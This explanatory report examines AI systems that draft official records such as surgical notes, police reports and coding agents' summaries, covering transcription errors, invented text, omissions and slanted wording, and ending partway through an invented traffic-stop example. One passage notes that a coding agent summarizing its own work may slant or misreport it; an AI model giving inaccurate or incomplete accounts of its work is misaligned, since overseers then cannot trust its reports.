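# AI systems that write the official record of what others did

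## Official records and the AI systems that now write them

An official record is a written account that an institution treats as its version of what happened. Hospitals, police departments, courts, insurers and companies rely on these accounts. Until recently, a person wrote nearly all of them, usually someone who had been there. Software built on large language models (AI systems that produce text) now drafts a growing share. It works from a recording, a dictation or a computer log, and in most settings a person reads and signs the result. In this report, the *record-writer* is the AI system that drafts the account, and the *recorded agent* is the person or AI system whose actions the account describes.

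Three things make a record official: someone has a duty to make it under a law, a professional rule or an employer's policy; people who did not see the event act on it; and it often lasts longer than any other evidence, as when the hospital deletes the recording and the witnesses forget or move away. It does not have to be accurate. A wrong record has the same standing as a right one until somebody with other evidence challenges it, and often nobody has any. People have always written imperfect records, so the fair comparison for an AI draft is the note that a tired surgeon or officer would have written instead.

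### Three kinds of record

The operative note is the surgeon's account of an operation. It records the procedure, the findings, anything removed or implanted, how much blood the patient lost, and any complications. Hospitals in the US Medicare program must have the surgeon write or dictate it immediately after surgery and sign it. The patient has the most at stake but was asleep during the operation. Nurses and doctors on the ward or in intensive care read the note first and use it to decide what to watch for overnight. Years later, another surgeon may read it before operating on the same abdomen, to learn how the first surgeon rejoined the bowel. Medical coders use it to prepare the bill, and in a malpractice suit the expert witnesses on both sides start with it.

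Police write reports on arrests, reported crimes and car crashes. The report is generally the only written record of such an encounter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Prosecutors use it when deciding whether to charge someone, and officers rely on it for details when they testify months or years later. Insurers use it to assess liability, and investigators consult it when someone accuses the officer of misconduct. It matters most in small cases. Stanley (2024) points out in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the lawyers and the judge in these cases often have only the report and the defendant's own account when they settle charges, plea bargains and sentences.

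The newest of the three is the account of work done by an AI agent. An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages, and that works through a task with little supervision. An agent asked to fix a software bug returns the altered code and a summary of the cause, the change and the tests it ran. An engineer reads the summary and decides whether to accept the change. A colleague or another agent may use it to continue the job, and after an outage investigators use it to work out what happened. The duty to write the summary is weaker than the surgeon's, and usually comes from a company procedure or a line in the agent's instructions. But a fuller record often survives, because the surrounding software keeps an *action log*, a list of actions that it captures as they happen and that the agent does not write. Few people read the log, which can run to thousands of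 lines, and the summary is meant to save them from having to.

### From the event to the file

All of these records pass through roughly the same steps.

1. Capture: a camera, a microphone or logging software takes in the event, or a person dictates or types the facts afterwards. The material from which the record-writer works is the *source*.
2. Transcription or event detection: speech recognition turns audio into text, or other software marks events, such as the moment in a surgical video when a stapler fires.
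3. Drafting: a language model turns this material into prose in the expected format. Its text, before any human edit, is the *first draft*.
4. Editing: a person corrects the draft and fills its gaps.
5. Signature: that person makes an *attestation*, a signed statement that they reviewed the record and that it is true.
6. Storage: the institution files the record. It may or may not also keep the source, the first draft and an *audit trail*, meaning data that show who made and changed the record, when, and from what source.
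7. Later use: someone who was not there reads the record and decides something.

Draft One, a police product from the body-camera maker Axon, follows the sequence closely. The officer selects a video file, the software transcribes its audio, and a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 when Stanley wrote) turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's first person. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the draft contains bracketed placeholders where the officer ought to add something, though the officer can also just delete them. After editing, EFF says, the officer signs an acknowledgment of having used Draft One and reviewed the text, then pastes the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also describes a more direct route, in which officers generate the draft and submit the report inside the company's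 own records system.

In medicine the usual tool is the ambient scribe. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes its introduction at the Cleveland Clinic. With consent, the software records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a formatted note in the electronic health record, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. A coding agent's summary needs no transcription. Often nobody edits or signs it, and an engineer who accepts the code accepts the summary too.

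### What can be wrong with a record

A record is *faithful* if the source supports it and it leaves out nothing material that the source shows. A record can be unfaithful in several ways, and a reader who has only the record can catch some of them more easily than others.

An *omission* is a material event in the source that the record leaves out. Suppose a video shows a surgeon nicking the bowel, seeing the hole and closing it with two stitches, but the note goes straight from freeing the scar tissue to closing the abdomen. Every sentence in the note is correct, but ward staff who rely on it have no reason to watch for a leak.

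A *fabrication* is a statement that the source does not support, whatever the intent. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes one from a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project that generated police reports with several AI tools. In an assault case, the input showed that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility and gave no reason. In the draft, the victim refused to go. That guess is plausible, but it changes how a reader sees both the injury and the victim.

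A recording can contain the words used in a report without supporting what the report says. *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (Axios, 2026) describes an example from Heber City, Utah, in December 2025. A body camera picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI draft applied words from the film to the officer, saying the officer had turned into a frog.

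*Framing* is wording, order or emphasis that changes what a reader concludes even though each statement is supported. "The officer ordered the man to stop four times before using the Taser" may be accurate, but if all four orders came within three seconds, a reader will overestimate the officer's patience. This example overlaps with omission, because the sentence misleads by leaving out how quickly the officer gave the orders.

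*Falsification* is any of these done in order to mislead. An officer who deletes the line showing that a search came before the suspect's consent, to save the arrest, has falsified the report. If software drops the same line while condensing a long transcript, that is an omission. The defendant is equally badly off in both cases, but the remedies differ because discipline may deter the officer but will not change the software.

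A record can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a surgeon who operated on the left kidney dictates "right," a draft with "right" in it is faithful but false. A statement can also be true but unfaithful, as when a record-writer adds that the nurses' sponge count was correct because notes of that kind nearly always include the phrase. The count may well have been correct, but the record-writer still fabricated the statement. Checking a record against its source can therefore establish only whether it is faithful. Somebody also has to check whether the source was right to establish whether the record is true.

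A *self-report* is an agent's own account of what it did, while a *third-party report* comes from a system other than the one that acted. A coding agent's closing summary is a self-report, but if a second model writes the summary from the action log, it is a third-party report. Police drafting software has features of both. Draft One did not make the arrest, so its first draft is a third-party report, but it writes as "I," and once the officer signs, the text goes into the file as the officer's own statement. A prosecutor reading it later cannot tell from the prose which parts came from the officer's memory and which came from the recorded audio.

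### How widely institutions use them

The best adoption figures come from American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes a national survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted from April to October 2025. Of these hospitals, 73% used AI for ambient documentation, the most common use, and about 77% used generative AI of some kind, up from 32% a year earlier. A hospital counts as a user whether the tool drafts most of its notes or only a handful, and the survey had no separate question about operative notes.

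Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. At Doximity, a professional network for physicians, 29% of those surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes, up from 20% the previous April. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* counts AI use for any professional purpose and gives a much higher figure, 81% of US physicians in 2026. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for the same survey. Use grows quickly when a health system commits to scribes. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, cites one system where over 7,000 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million encounters within 14 months.

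In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* in August 2025 were using a scribe. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40% of 598 were using one and another 23% had used one before. Both surveys ran online and drew different samples, so differences in who answered may explain some of the rise.

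No comparable count exists for the police. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) concluded that nobody could know how many departments were using such tools. Some states have since passed disclosure laws, but each of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies makes its own choice about using them. Axon's sales figures show that departments are clearly buying AI products, but the figures cover bundles, so they don't show how many reports begin as AI drafts. In Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chief executive said that more than 500 agencies had Axon Assistant, a body-camera assistant that also translates and answers policy questions, and that bookings for the company's AI package were about $750 million for the year. In August, Axon (2026) told shareholders that revenue from its AI line had grown by nearly 700% in twelve months.

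Broader surveys also leave unclear how many police agencies use AI to write reports. When the National Policing Institute polled 217 law enforcement attendees at an accreditation conference, 38% said their agency used AI and 32% said it was testing or evaluating some, but the question covered every kind of AI. Local reporting suggests that use is spreading from a low base. Jones (2026) wrote in September of a "small but growing number" of Michigan departments in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, and McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that San Diego had asked vendors for information in July. Use can also widen quickly within a department that has the software. Axon set Draft One to exclude felonies and arrests by default, but Stanley notes that by late 2024 Axon executives were saying that most agencies actively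 using the product used it for all incidents.

A coding agent ordinarily ends a task by writing a summary, and often also writes the description that goes into the project's permanent history. A company that adopts the agent therefore adopts its record-writing too, usually without deciding to.

### The case for letting software write

Buyers most often say they want these systems to reduce paperwork. In one survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists memo, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four, at a time when many departments cannot fill their posts. An Oklahoma City sergeant told a Fortune reporter (2024) that the AI produced a report in eight seconds that would have taken 30 to 45 minutes to write. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 80% of the British doctors already using scribes reported spending less time on documentation, and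 70% reported a lighter mental load. These are self-reports, and studies that timed the work have given mixed results. Some of the paperwork is also useful. Stanley, following the law professor Andrew Ferguson, argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the limits on their power, and that a ready-made draft takes that exercise away.

The second reason is that people write records from imperfect memory. Surgeons' own notes contain errors too, and an officer writing at the end of a shift has to reconstruct conversations from hours before. The Oklahoma City draft included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. In Portage, Michigan, where police use Draft One, the assistant police chief told Daily Press for *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026)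 that reports are more accurate because officers now speak their observations aloud for the camera. Sometimes the alternative to an AI-written record is no record. One doctor interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* pointed out that the handoff from the operating room to intensive care currently has no documentation.

The car's color added a fact to the sergeant's report, but he also put his name to something he could not recall. Stanley objects that an officer's memory and a camera's recording used to be two pieces of evidence, and a report that merely summarizes the recording leaves one. Both the benefit and the objection seem valid. Such a report will probably be more complete about what the microphone caught, but less useful for checking the recording.

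Self-interest can also slant a record, even when its writer doesn't lie. The surgeon whose slip caused the bleeding writes the note about it, and the officer who used force writes the account of why it was necessary. An AI system has no license or pension to protect, which may be the best argument for using one. That argument applies only when the system records someone else's actions, so it doesn't cover a coding agent summarizing its own work. Even when the system describes someone else, the draft goes through that person before anyone else sees it. The software's instructions could also favor one side. Stanley observes that Axon's customers are the police and never the defendants, and that unless the company publishes those instructions, outsiders cannot rule out an instruction to describe the officer's actions as constitutional.

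## Choosing what the record is written from

An AI system that writes a record has only its source to work from, so it cannot faithfully record anything the source did not capture. The choice of source therefore limits what a draft can properly contain, whichever model and instructions are used.

Suppose a surgeon divides a piece of bowel with a stapler. The video shows the jaws closing and the row of staples, but not that the tissue felt thick. The stapler may log the second it fired, but not what was between its jaws. A microphone picks up the surgeon asking for a different cartridge. A form has a box for "stapled." The surgeon's dictation afterwards can explain why the bowel had to come out, if the surgeon remembers and chooses to say so. Each of these sources misses something the next surgeon might need.

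The software drafts the record from the material it is given, which may be less than the equipment recorded. For example, a body camera records video and audio, but a drafting tool may use only the audio. Someone can check the video later, but the draft was written without it.

### Sound from a body camera

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months in 2024 and did not continue using it. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told the city's Assembly afterwards that the program analyzed only audio, so officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud, according to *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (Early, 2024). Reviewing the drafts also took up some of the time that the software saved. Much of what officers notice makes no sound, such as glassy eyes, a bulge in a waistband, skid marks, or a hand moving toward a glove compartment. These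 details are among the most important to include in a report because they often justify the search or the arrest.

Draft One fills the gap by prompting the officer for details such as the suspect's appearance or the state of the scene, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). A rival product, Code Four, analyzes video as well as audio. Officers can also describe aloud what they see, as they do in Portage, Michigan. Narration helps, but it turns part of the recording into dictation. "He's reaching for something" is the officer's interpretation, and a draft that states the reach as a fact relies on the officer's word. A reader who knows only that the report came from a body-camera recording may trust that statement too much.

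An audio recording preserves speech that people miss or forget. Police users told the COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community-policing office, that AI transcription catches speech the officer did not notice. The car color in the Oklahoma City draft is an example. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told The Park Record that Draft One's reports were usually more detailed than the ones he would have typed. But a microphone picks up any sound that is loud enough, whether or not it is relevant to the case.

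That is how a Disney film led an AI-written report to say that a Heber City officer had turned into a frog. The details are less certain than the headlines suggested. TechSpot names Draft One as the tool and says the officer caught the error before submitting the report, while FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* is mainly about Code Four, which the department was testing at the same time. The Park Record reports that Police Chief Parker Sever told the City Council a very similar story in late October 2025, before Heber City's own trial began. In Sever's version, the report came from the police in West Jordan, the film was something like "Harry Potter," and there was also a magic book that granted wishes. There may have been two such reports, or one that changed in the retelling.

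In every version, film dialogue enters the transcript like any other words, and a language model that reads only the transcript cannot reliably tell that they came from a television. According to TechSpot, police departments say that Draft One does not invent things because its makers adjusted it to output only what is in the audio. That would not have helped here, because the film was in the audio. The frog was also an easy error to catch. If the television had been showing a crime drama, a line such as "he's got a gun" could have gone into the report without anyone noticing. Heber City kept using the technology, and in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) Sever rated the AI's reports above those his officers used to write.

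### Errors in speech recognition

The frog draft at least started from words that somebody, if only a cartoon character, had spoken. Speech recognition can also get the words wrong. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words people spoke.

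Speech recognition has high error rates on body-camera audio. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer. In a passage of 484 words, it replaced 84, dropped 46 and added 27, an error rate of 32.4%. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, measured an error rate of 61.9% for a small Whisper model and 37.3% after they trained it further on police recordings. The error rate was 37.8% on simple traffic stops and 78.9% on crash scenes. Before the extra training, the model transcribed "on North Ammon Road headed south" as "on Am south," which removes the location from a crash report.

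Both tests were tiny. Senthil and Fokoué had six test recordings, and Vishnoi and colleagues collected eight, some of them from television and the British Parliament. Neither team tested a product that police departments buy, so the figures don't show how Draft One would score. They suggest that recognition is worst in confused scenes, where a report is likely to matter most. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) describes the same difficulty with overlapping speech, and adds that body cameras can pick up civilians less clearly than officers. When that happens, the draft is more likely to omit the civilian's words than the officer's, and the civilian cannot edit it to restore them.

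A transcript also has to assign each word to a speaker. Vishnoi and colleagues' system divides the recording into stretches by voice, then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it longest. When two people talk at once, the system can assign a word to the wrong speaker. This matters because "I had it in my hand" means something different coming from the driver than from the officer. Filtering out noise was only a partial remedy because it made voices easier to tell apart but distorted sounds needed to recognize words, so the team processed two versions of each recording in parallel.

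Speech recognizers sometimes write words when nobody has spoken. Whisper builds its text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, and can produce a fluent sentence from noise. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcriptions, and about 38% of those cases included something potentially harmful or misleading, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Whisper was more likely to invent text when there were long pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, pause more, so the software more often adds words they didn't say. Developers also train other recognizers on Whisper's output, which can give those recognizers the same fault.

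The rates are far higher when a recording contains no speech. Whisper's large model wrote text for 40.3% of such inputs in a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.9% on their test set, which they cut to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), two newer recognizers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each wrote text for 25.2% of noise-only files, and a system designed to detect its own uncertainty did so for 4.5%.

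These percentages come from clips without speech, so they don't measure how much of a police report software made up. Still, a body camera runs while an officer walks, drives and waits, so its recordings contain many stretches without speech. Software can remove many of these before speech recognition starts. The invented text that remains tends to be short and ordinary, such as fillers, subtitle phrases and repeated acknowledgments, but an invented "okay" just after an officer asks to search a car would look like consent.

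### Thin sources

Despite these faults, a recording holds much of what people said. Some record-writers are given far less. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, Ellis (2025), a federal judge, explained the decision to restrict the force that immigration agents could use on protesters, journalists and clergy in the Chicago area. A footnote on page 11 describes body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report. The agent gave ChatGPT "a brief sentence about an encounter and several images."

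Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Ellis had called out agents for using AI to write use-of-force reports, but her footnote describes only one instance and does not identify the kind of report. She added that if agents do write their use-of-force reports with ChatGPT, they are even harder to believe, and the practice "may explain the inaccuracy" of those reports. She did not trace any particular error to ChatGPT, and agents could have written the inaccurate statements she listed without it. One use-of-force report described protesters as increasingly hostile, but by her account the video showed them simply standing there when agents first used force. An appeals court threw out her injunction in March 2026, calling it "overbroad," according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026).

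Whatever the report was for, its source contained too little information for a narrative of force. Under Homeland Security policy, as Ellis summarizes it, officers are to give a warning when feasible and then a reasonable chance to comply. A report on the use of force therefore has to cover what the agent said, how long the agent waited and what the person did in the meantime. One sentence and a few still pictures can hardly establish that sequence. ChatGPT could leave it out or guess, and asking for a full narrative encourages guessing.

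The judge learned about the request because the agent's camera was running. Better material may well have been available, but footage has gaps too. Another video from the same day shows almost nothing but a car's back seat.

### Video of operations

Surgery is the best place to test video as a source. Surgeons who operate through small incisions already work from a camera image, so a hospital can save the video and compare the written note with it.

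Abhinav Khanna and colleagues made that comparison for 158 robot-assisted prostate removals at one referral hospital, in a 2025 study in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*. A computer-vision algorithm detected the steps of each operation in the video. The system matched each step to a passage the team had written in advance and joined the passages into a report. Experts then checked that report and the surgeon's own against the raw video.

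| | Surgeons' reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy with the video | 84 (53.2%) | 46 (29.1%) |
| At least one clinically significant discrepancy | 43 (27.2%) | 20 (12.7%) |
| No clinically significant discrepancy ("accuracy") | 72.8% | 87.3% |

The American College of Surgeons' *Can Operative Reports Be Enhanced with AI Analysis of Surgical Video?* (2025) summarized the result for members as showing that AI reports were more accurate than surgeons'. The first column matters more for anyone who treats the surgeon's note as the gold standard, because it shows that over a quarter of the notes differed from the video in a way that mattered clinically.

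But the comparison favors the software. The video was the AI's only source and also the standard for judging both reports, whereas the surgeon knew things the camera didn't show. Surgeons got no credit for recording those things correctly. Two of the study's ten authors, Tamir Wolf and Dotan Asselmann, had worked at Theator, a company that sells surgical video analysis, according to the affiliations AUANews (2024) printed for an earlier paper by the group. A repeat of the study by people with no stake in the product would be useful.

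If the text is written in advance, the software can't make up a complication for which it has no passage, but it can still miss a step or detect the wrong one. The group's 2024 step detector, described in *Latest Advancements and Future Directions in Prostate Cancer Surgery*, agreed with human labels 92.8% of the time overall. Agreement was 97.3% for the step that joins the bladder to the urethra, but only 76.8% for the final inspection and extraction, when a surgeon would normally look for bleeding.

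The same design keeps unusual events out of the report, because a passage tied to a step describes how that step normally goes. If the new join leaks and the surgeon has to restitch it, the detector may correctly report a join and the software will insert the usual text, unless someone has written a passage for leaks and trained the detector to recognize them. The system also cannot give the surgeon's reasons. According to the paper, as quoted in ACSH's *Surgical Storytelling*, operative reports are responsible for the "what," "why," and "how" of surgery. Video shows what the surgeon did and much of how, but it cannot show why the surgeon spared a nerve on one side and cut it on the other. ACSH also notes the irony that hospitals had earlier adopted prewritten templates, which surgeons edit, to fix bad notes.

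A study of gallbladder operations suggests how templates can go wrong when surgeons use them. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, with its lower third separated from the liver. This "critical view of safety" helps prevent injury to the bile duct. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, had three surgeons review 279 videos twice each and took the majority's judgment as the truth. By that standard, the operating surgeon achieved the view in 207 operations, or 74.2%, but the written reports recorded it in 92.5%.

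In 72 operations the surgeon did not achieve the view. The reports recorded it as achieved in 59 of these and as not achieved in seven, and did not mention it in six. Dayan and colleagues suggest three causes: surgeons write from memory, their templates assume success, and the prospect of a lawsuit may push them to claim success. Theator's software, which had only the video, correctly identified the view as not achieved in 62 of the 72.

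But the software made the opposite mistake in 63 of the 207 operations where the surgeon had achieved the view, marking it as missed. The software and the reports each matched the experts in 206 operations, or 73.8%. About half of the software's findings that a surgeon had missed the view were wrong, and each would put a false admission in the patient's file if the software wrote the sentence unaided. It is therefore unsuitable for that task, but useful for prompting a surgeon to look at the video again. The experts' judgments were not fully reliable either, because the three experts split two to one in a quarter of the cases.

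Those systems used computer vision built for surgery. Stueker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery*, instead gave 15 videos of gallbladder operations and 15 of appendix operations to two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models detected vessel clips in every gallbladder video. But GPT-4o correctly described the step in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery in only 6.7% of reports, and Gemini in 33.3%. The models rarely omitted this step, the most dangerous in the operation, so most of their reports included a wrong description of it.

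Surgeons did better than the models in the appendix operations, where Stueker and colleagues could also check the surgeons' original reports. About 94% of the entries in those reports had no significant discrepancy with the video, compared with 77% for Gemini and 49% for GPT-4o, which also left 27% incomplete because it reached its input limit. The models typically erred by including something that had not happened. GPT-4o did this 23 times, Gemini 15 times and the surgeons once.

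This contradicts the prostate study less than it seems to. Khanna and colleagues counted whole reports, whereas the 94% is a share of individual entries, and the surgeons' seven significant errors could have affected nearly half of the 15 appendix reports. The models also worked from only one frame for every 15 seconds of video, and the team had to discard some frames that Gemini's safety filter flagged as harmful. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better with the same frames. But no model can see a surgical clip being applied between two frames, so a hospital testing such a tool should ask how often it samples the video.

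A newer system at the University of Miami already drafts notes for real patients. According to the Miller School of Medicine's *AI Surgical Agent Cuts Documentation Time and Reproduces Published Research in Minutes*, it identifies steps, instruments and anatomy on video of robotic surgery, and language models inside the hospital's record system turn the findings into a note. Median time to a signed note fell from about 26 minutes to under two. The system picked up details surgeons often leave out, such as secondary procedures and ultrasound use during the operation. The Miami team had earlier found that written reports omit about one in five clinically meaningful events.

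Surgeons made about six edits per case, most often because the software had confused an artery with a vein. This count includes only the errors surgeons noticed, so it doesn't show how many remained in the signed notes. Miami is also ahead of most of the field. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a September 2026 review, examined 39 reports on AI for gallbladder surgery and found 24 still at the stage of offline trials or internal validation.

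### Combining sources

Dictation remains the main source for reasons, for what the surgeon felt by hand, and for anything outside the camera's view. It is also the source most vulnerable to faulty memory and self-interest, and ACSH notes that surgeons may dictate many hours or even days after the operation. A form makes sure somebody answers certain questions, but it has no questions about events its designer did not foresee, and a box ticked by default may stay ticked. Device data are precise but narrow. Surgical robots record instrument motion and system events, as *Advancing Genitourinary Cancer Surgery* describes, but a log entry for a movement does not show whether the movement was a good idea. The action logs of AI agents have a similar limit.

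Using two sources fills some gaps, but the sources can disagree. If the video shows one clip on an artery and the surgeon dictates two, the record-writer should show the surgeon both versions instead of silently picking one. The surgeon may have placed the second clip while the camera pointed elsewhere, or may have remembered the usual number instead of the actual one.

An institution choosing a tool can start by listing the facts its records must contain and asking which source could show each one. If no source can show a fact, the draft should have a blank that a person must fill, because a blank is easier to notice than a plausible but unsupported sentence.

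| Source | What it can show | What it misses or gets wrong | What a person must add or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Spoken words, their order and timing | Silent events; background voices; misheard or invented words; wrong speaker | What people saw and did; who said any sentence that matters |
| Video | Visible actions, instruments and, with a close view, anatomy | Reasons, touch, events off camera or between sampled frames | Why someone acted; complications; look-alike structures |
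| Dictation | Reasons, judgment, what the speaker saw or felt | Whatever the speaker forgot, got wrong or preferred to leave out | Sides, counts and times, against another source |
| Form or template | Answers to questions chosen in advance | Unexpected events; defaults that nobody changed | Anything unusual; every prefilled answer |
| Device data | Exact times, settings and movements | Meaning, purpose and effect on the patient or suspect | What the device was acting on, and what happened next |
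| Short prompt with still images | The few facts typed in, and single moments | Most of the sequence, including warnings and waiting times | Nearly everything; better to start from a fuller source |

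## How omissions, slanted wording and inventions enter a draft

Even a perfect transcript can lead to an unfaithful record. Fifteen minutes of conversation comes to roughly 2,000 words, and a note about it may have 200, so the note must leave out most of what people said. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, says that a transcript only has to match the speech, while writing the record takes judgment about what is relevant, how to organize it and what the reader can safely do without. The researchers quoted in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* compare the software to another clinician in the room, who selects what to include and brings in assumptions, rather than to a stenographer.

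A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from its instructions, the transcript and the text it has produced so far. It learned to do this from a huge quantity of other writing. The transcript usually has the strongest influence, so most sentences in most drafts are right. But where the transcript is thin, muddled or unusual, the model can fall back on what records of that kind normally contain.

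### From transcript to prose

The model selects, shortens and words the material together as it writes each sentence, but its mistakes are easier to recognize one task at a time.

The model has to work out who is speaking. A transcript often labels voices only by number, and the model infers from the conversation which voice belongs to the patient or the driver. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Axon, describe the drafting system built there and acknowledge that some words may already carry the wrong label. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) collected examples of the same problem from a clinical pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another credited the patient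 with a remark about side effects that the clinician had made. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* that a second language model can repair a transcript, including its speaker labels, before drafting starts. A wrong repair would be hard to notice because the result would read smoothly.

When a model selects what to include in a record, it tends to keep what records typically contain. This works for a routine visit but can omit the one unusual remark that mattered. At Davis, one draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and the physician gave that error the highest severity score. Another left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Durham University warns that drafts may also omit patients' emotions, uncertainty and own explanations of their illness, because these don't fit a standard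 biomedical note.

When an AI system shortens an instruction, it tends to drop the conditions. One of the Davis physicians told a patient to continue a medication only under certain circumstances, and the draft reduced this to "take for one month." Another wanted blood drawn one week before the follow-up appointment, which became "have blood drawn in 1 week." Both short versions look complete, so readers can't tell from the draft that something is missing.

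People also tell things out of order, so the model has to rearrange what they say, usually by time in a police report and by topic in a clinical note. A fact can lose its context when it is moved. In one Davis draft, the model confused a medication the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before. Order can also suggest a cause. "He argued with the clerk. The window broke" makes most readers think he broke the window, and a model may even add a "because" that nobody said.

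Most records have a fixed layout, with headings that people expect to be filled in. If nobody mentioned allergies, the model still has an "Allergies" heading to complete, and the most ordinary entry is that the patient has none. This is one way "normal" findings that nobody stated get into a draft. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes draft notes with the phrase "no masses found," although nobody in the recordings had mentioned any. An invented negative is worse than a blank, because the next doctor will assume that somebody examined the patient and may skip the examination.

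A standard phrase can also replace something the source does contain. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Notes are expected to give advice under a heading for the plan. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft that included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. A police template with a line about reading suspects their rights carries a similar risk.

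The placeholders in Axon's drafts are meant to prevent such guesses, and the officer must edit every one before moving on, according to Kulkarni and colleagues. They work only if the model inserts one where information is missing. If it writes a plausible sentence instead, nothing marks the gap for the officer.

Finally, the model's choice of verbs can imply a judgment. If a driver said something in answer to a question, the draft can report that he "claimed" or "admitted" it. Passive wording such as "the vehicle was searched" or "the duct was injured" leaves out who searched the vehicle or whose instrument injured the duct. If three officers were at the scene, a court would need testimony to learn which of them did the search. Police officers and surgeons often use the passive like this, so a model trained on their prose may well do the same.

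### One traffic stop, three drafts

In the following invented traffic stop, the source completely and correctly describes what a body camera recorded, so any error must come from the drafting. The source contains twelve facts, four of them material.

1. At 9:14 p.m. the officer stops a gray sedan for a broken taillight.
2. It is raining.
3. The driver pulls into a gas station.
4. The officer asks for his license and registration.
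5. The driver hands over his license.
6. He says the registration is in the glove compartment.
7. The officer says, "Go ahead and get it." (Material)
8. The driver reaches toward the glove compartment. The officer says, "Wait," and the driver stops before touching it. (Material)
9. The officer asks to search the car, and the driver says, "I'd rather you didn't." (Material)
10. The officer searches the car and finds nothing illegal. (Material)
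11. The officer gives the driver a written warning for the taillight.
12. The driver leaves at 9:31 p.m.

The four material facts bear on whether the driver did anything suspicious and whether the officer had grounds or permission to search. A faithful draft has to include them:

> At 9:14 p.m. I stopped a gray sedan for a broken taillight. The driver gave me his license and said the registration was in the glove compartment. I told him to get it. He reached toward the compartment, and when I said "Wait," he stopped before touching it. I asked to search the car, and he said, "I'd rather you didn't." I searched it and found nothing illegal. [OFFICER: give the reason for the search.] I gave him a written warning, and he left at 9:31 p.m.

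The draft leaves out the rain and the gas station, which nobody is likely to need. The source does not show why the officer searched the car, so the draft has a blank there.

The second draft omits two material facts:

> At 9:14 p.m. I stopped a gray sedan for a broken taillight. The driver gave me his license. He reached toward the glove compartment, and when I said "Wait," he stopped before touching it. The vehicle was searched, and nothing illegal was found. I gave him a written warning, and he left at 9:31 p.m.

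Everything in the report is true, but it omits the officer's permission to open the glove compartment, so the driver seems to have reached for it unprompted. It also omits the driver's objection to the search, so a supervisor reading the report would have no reason to ask about it. The passive sentence helps hide the omission, since "I searched the vehicle" would at least prompt a reader to ask why.

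The third draft contains all four material facts and slants them:

> At 9:14 p.m. I stopped a gray sedan for a broken taillight. The driver gave me his license but not his registration. He reached toward the glove compartment and stopped short of it only when I said "Wait." He would not agree to a search of the car. I searched it and found nothing illegal. He had told me his registration was in the glove compartment, and I had told him to get it. I gave him a written warning, and he left at 9:31 p.m.

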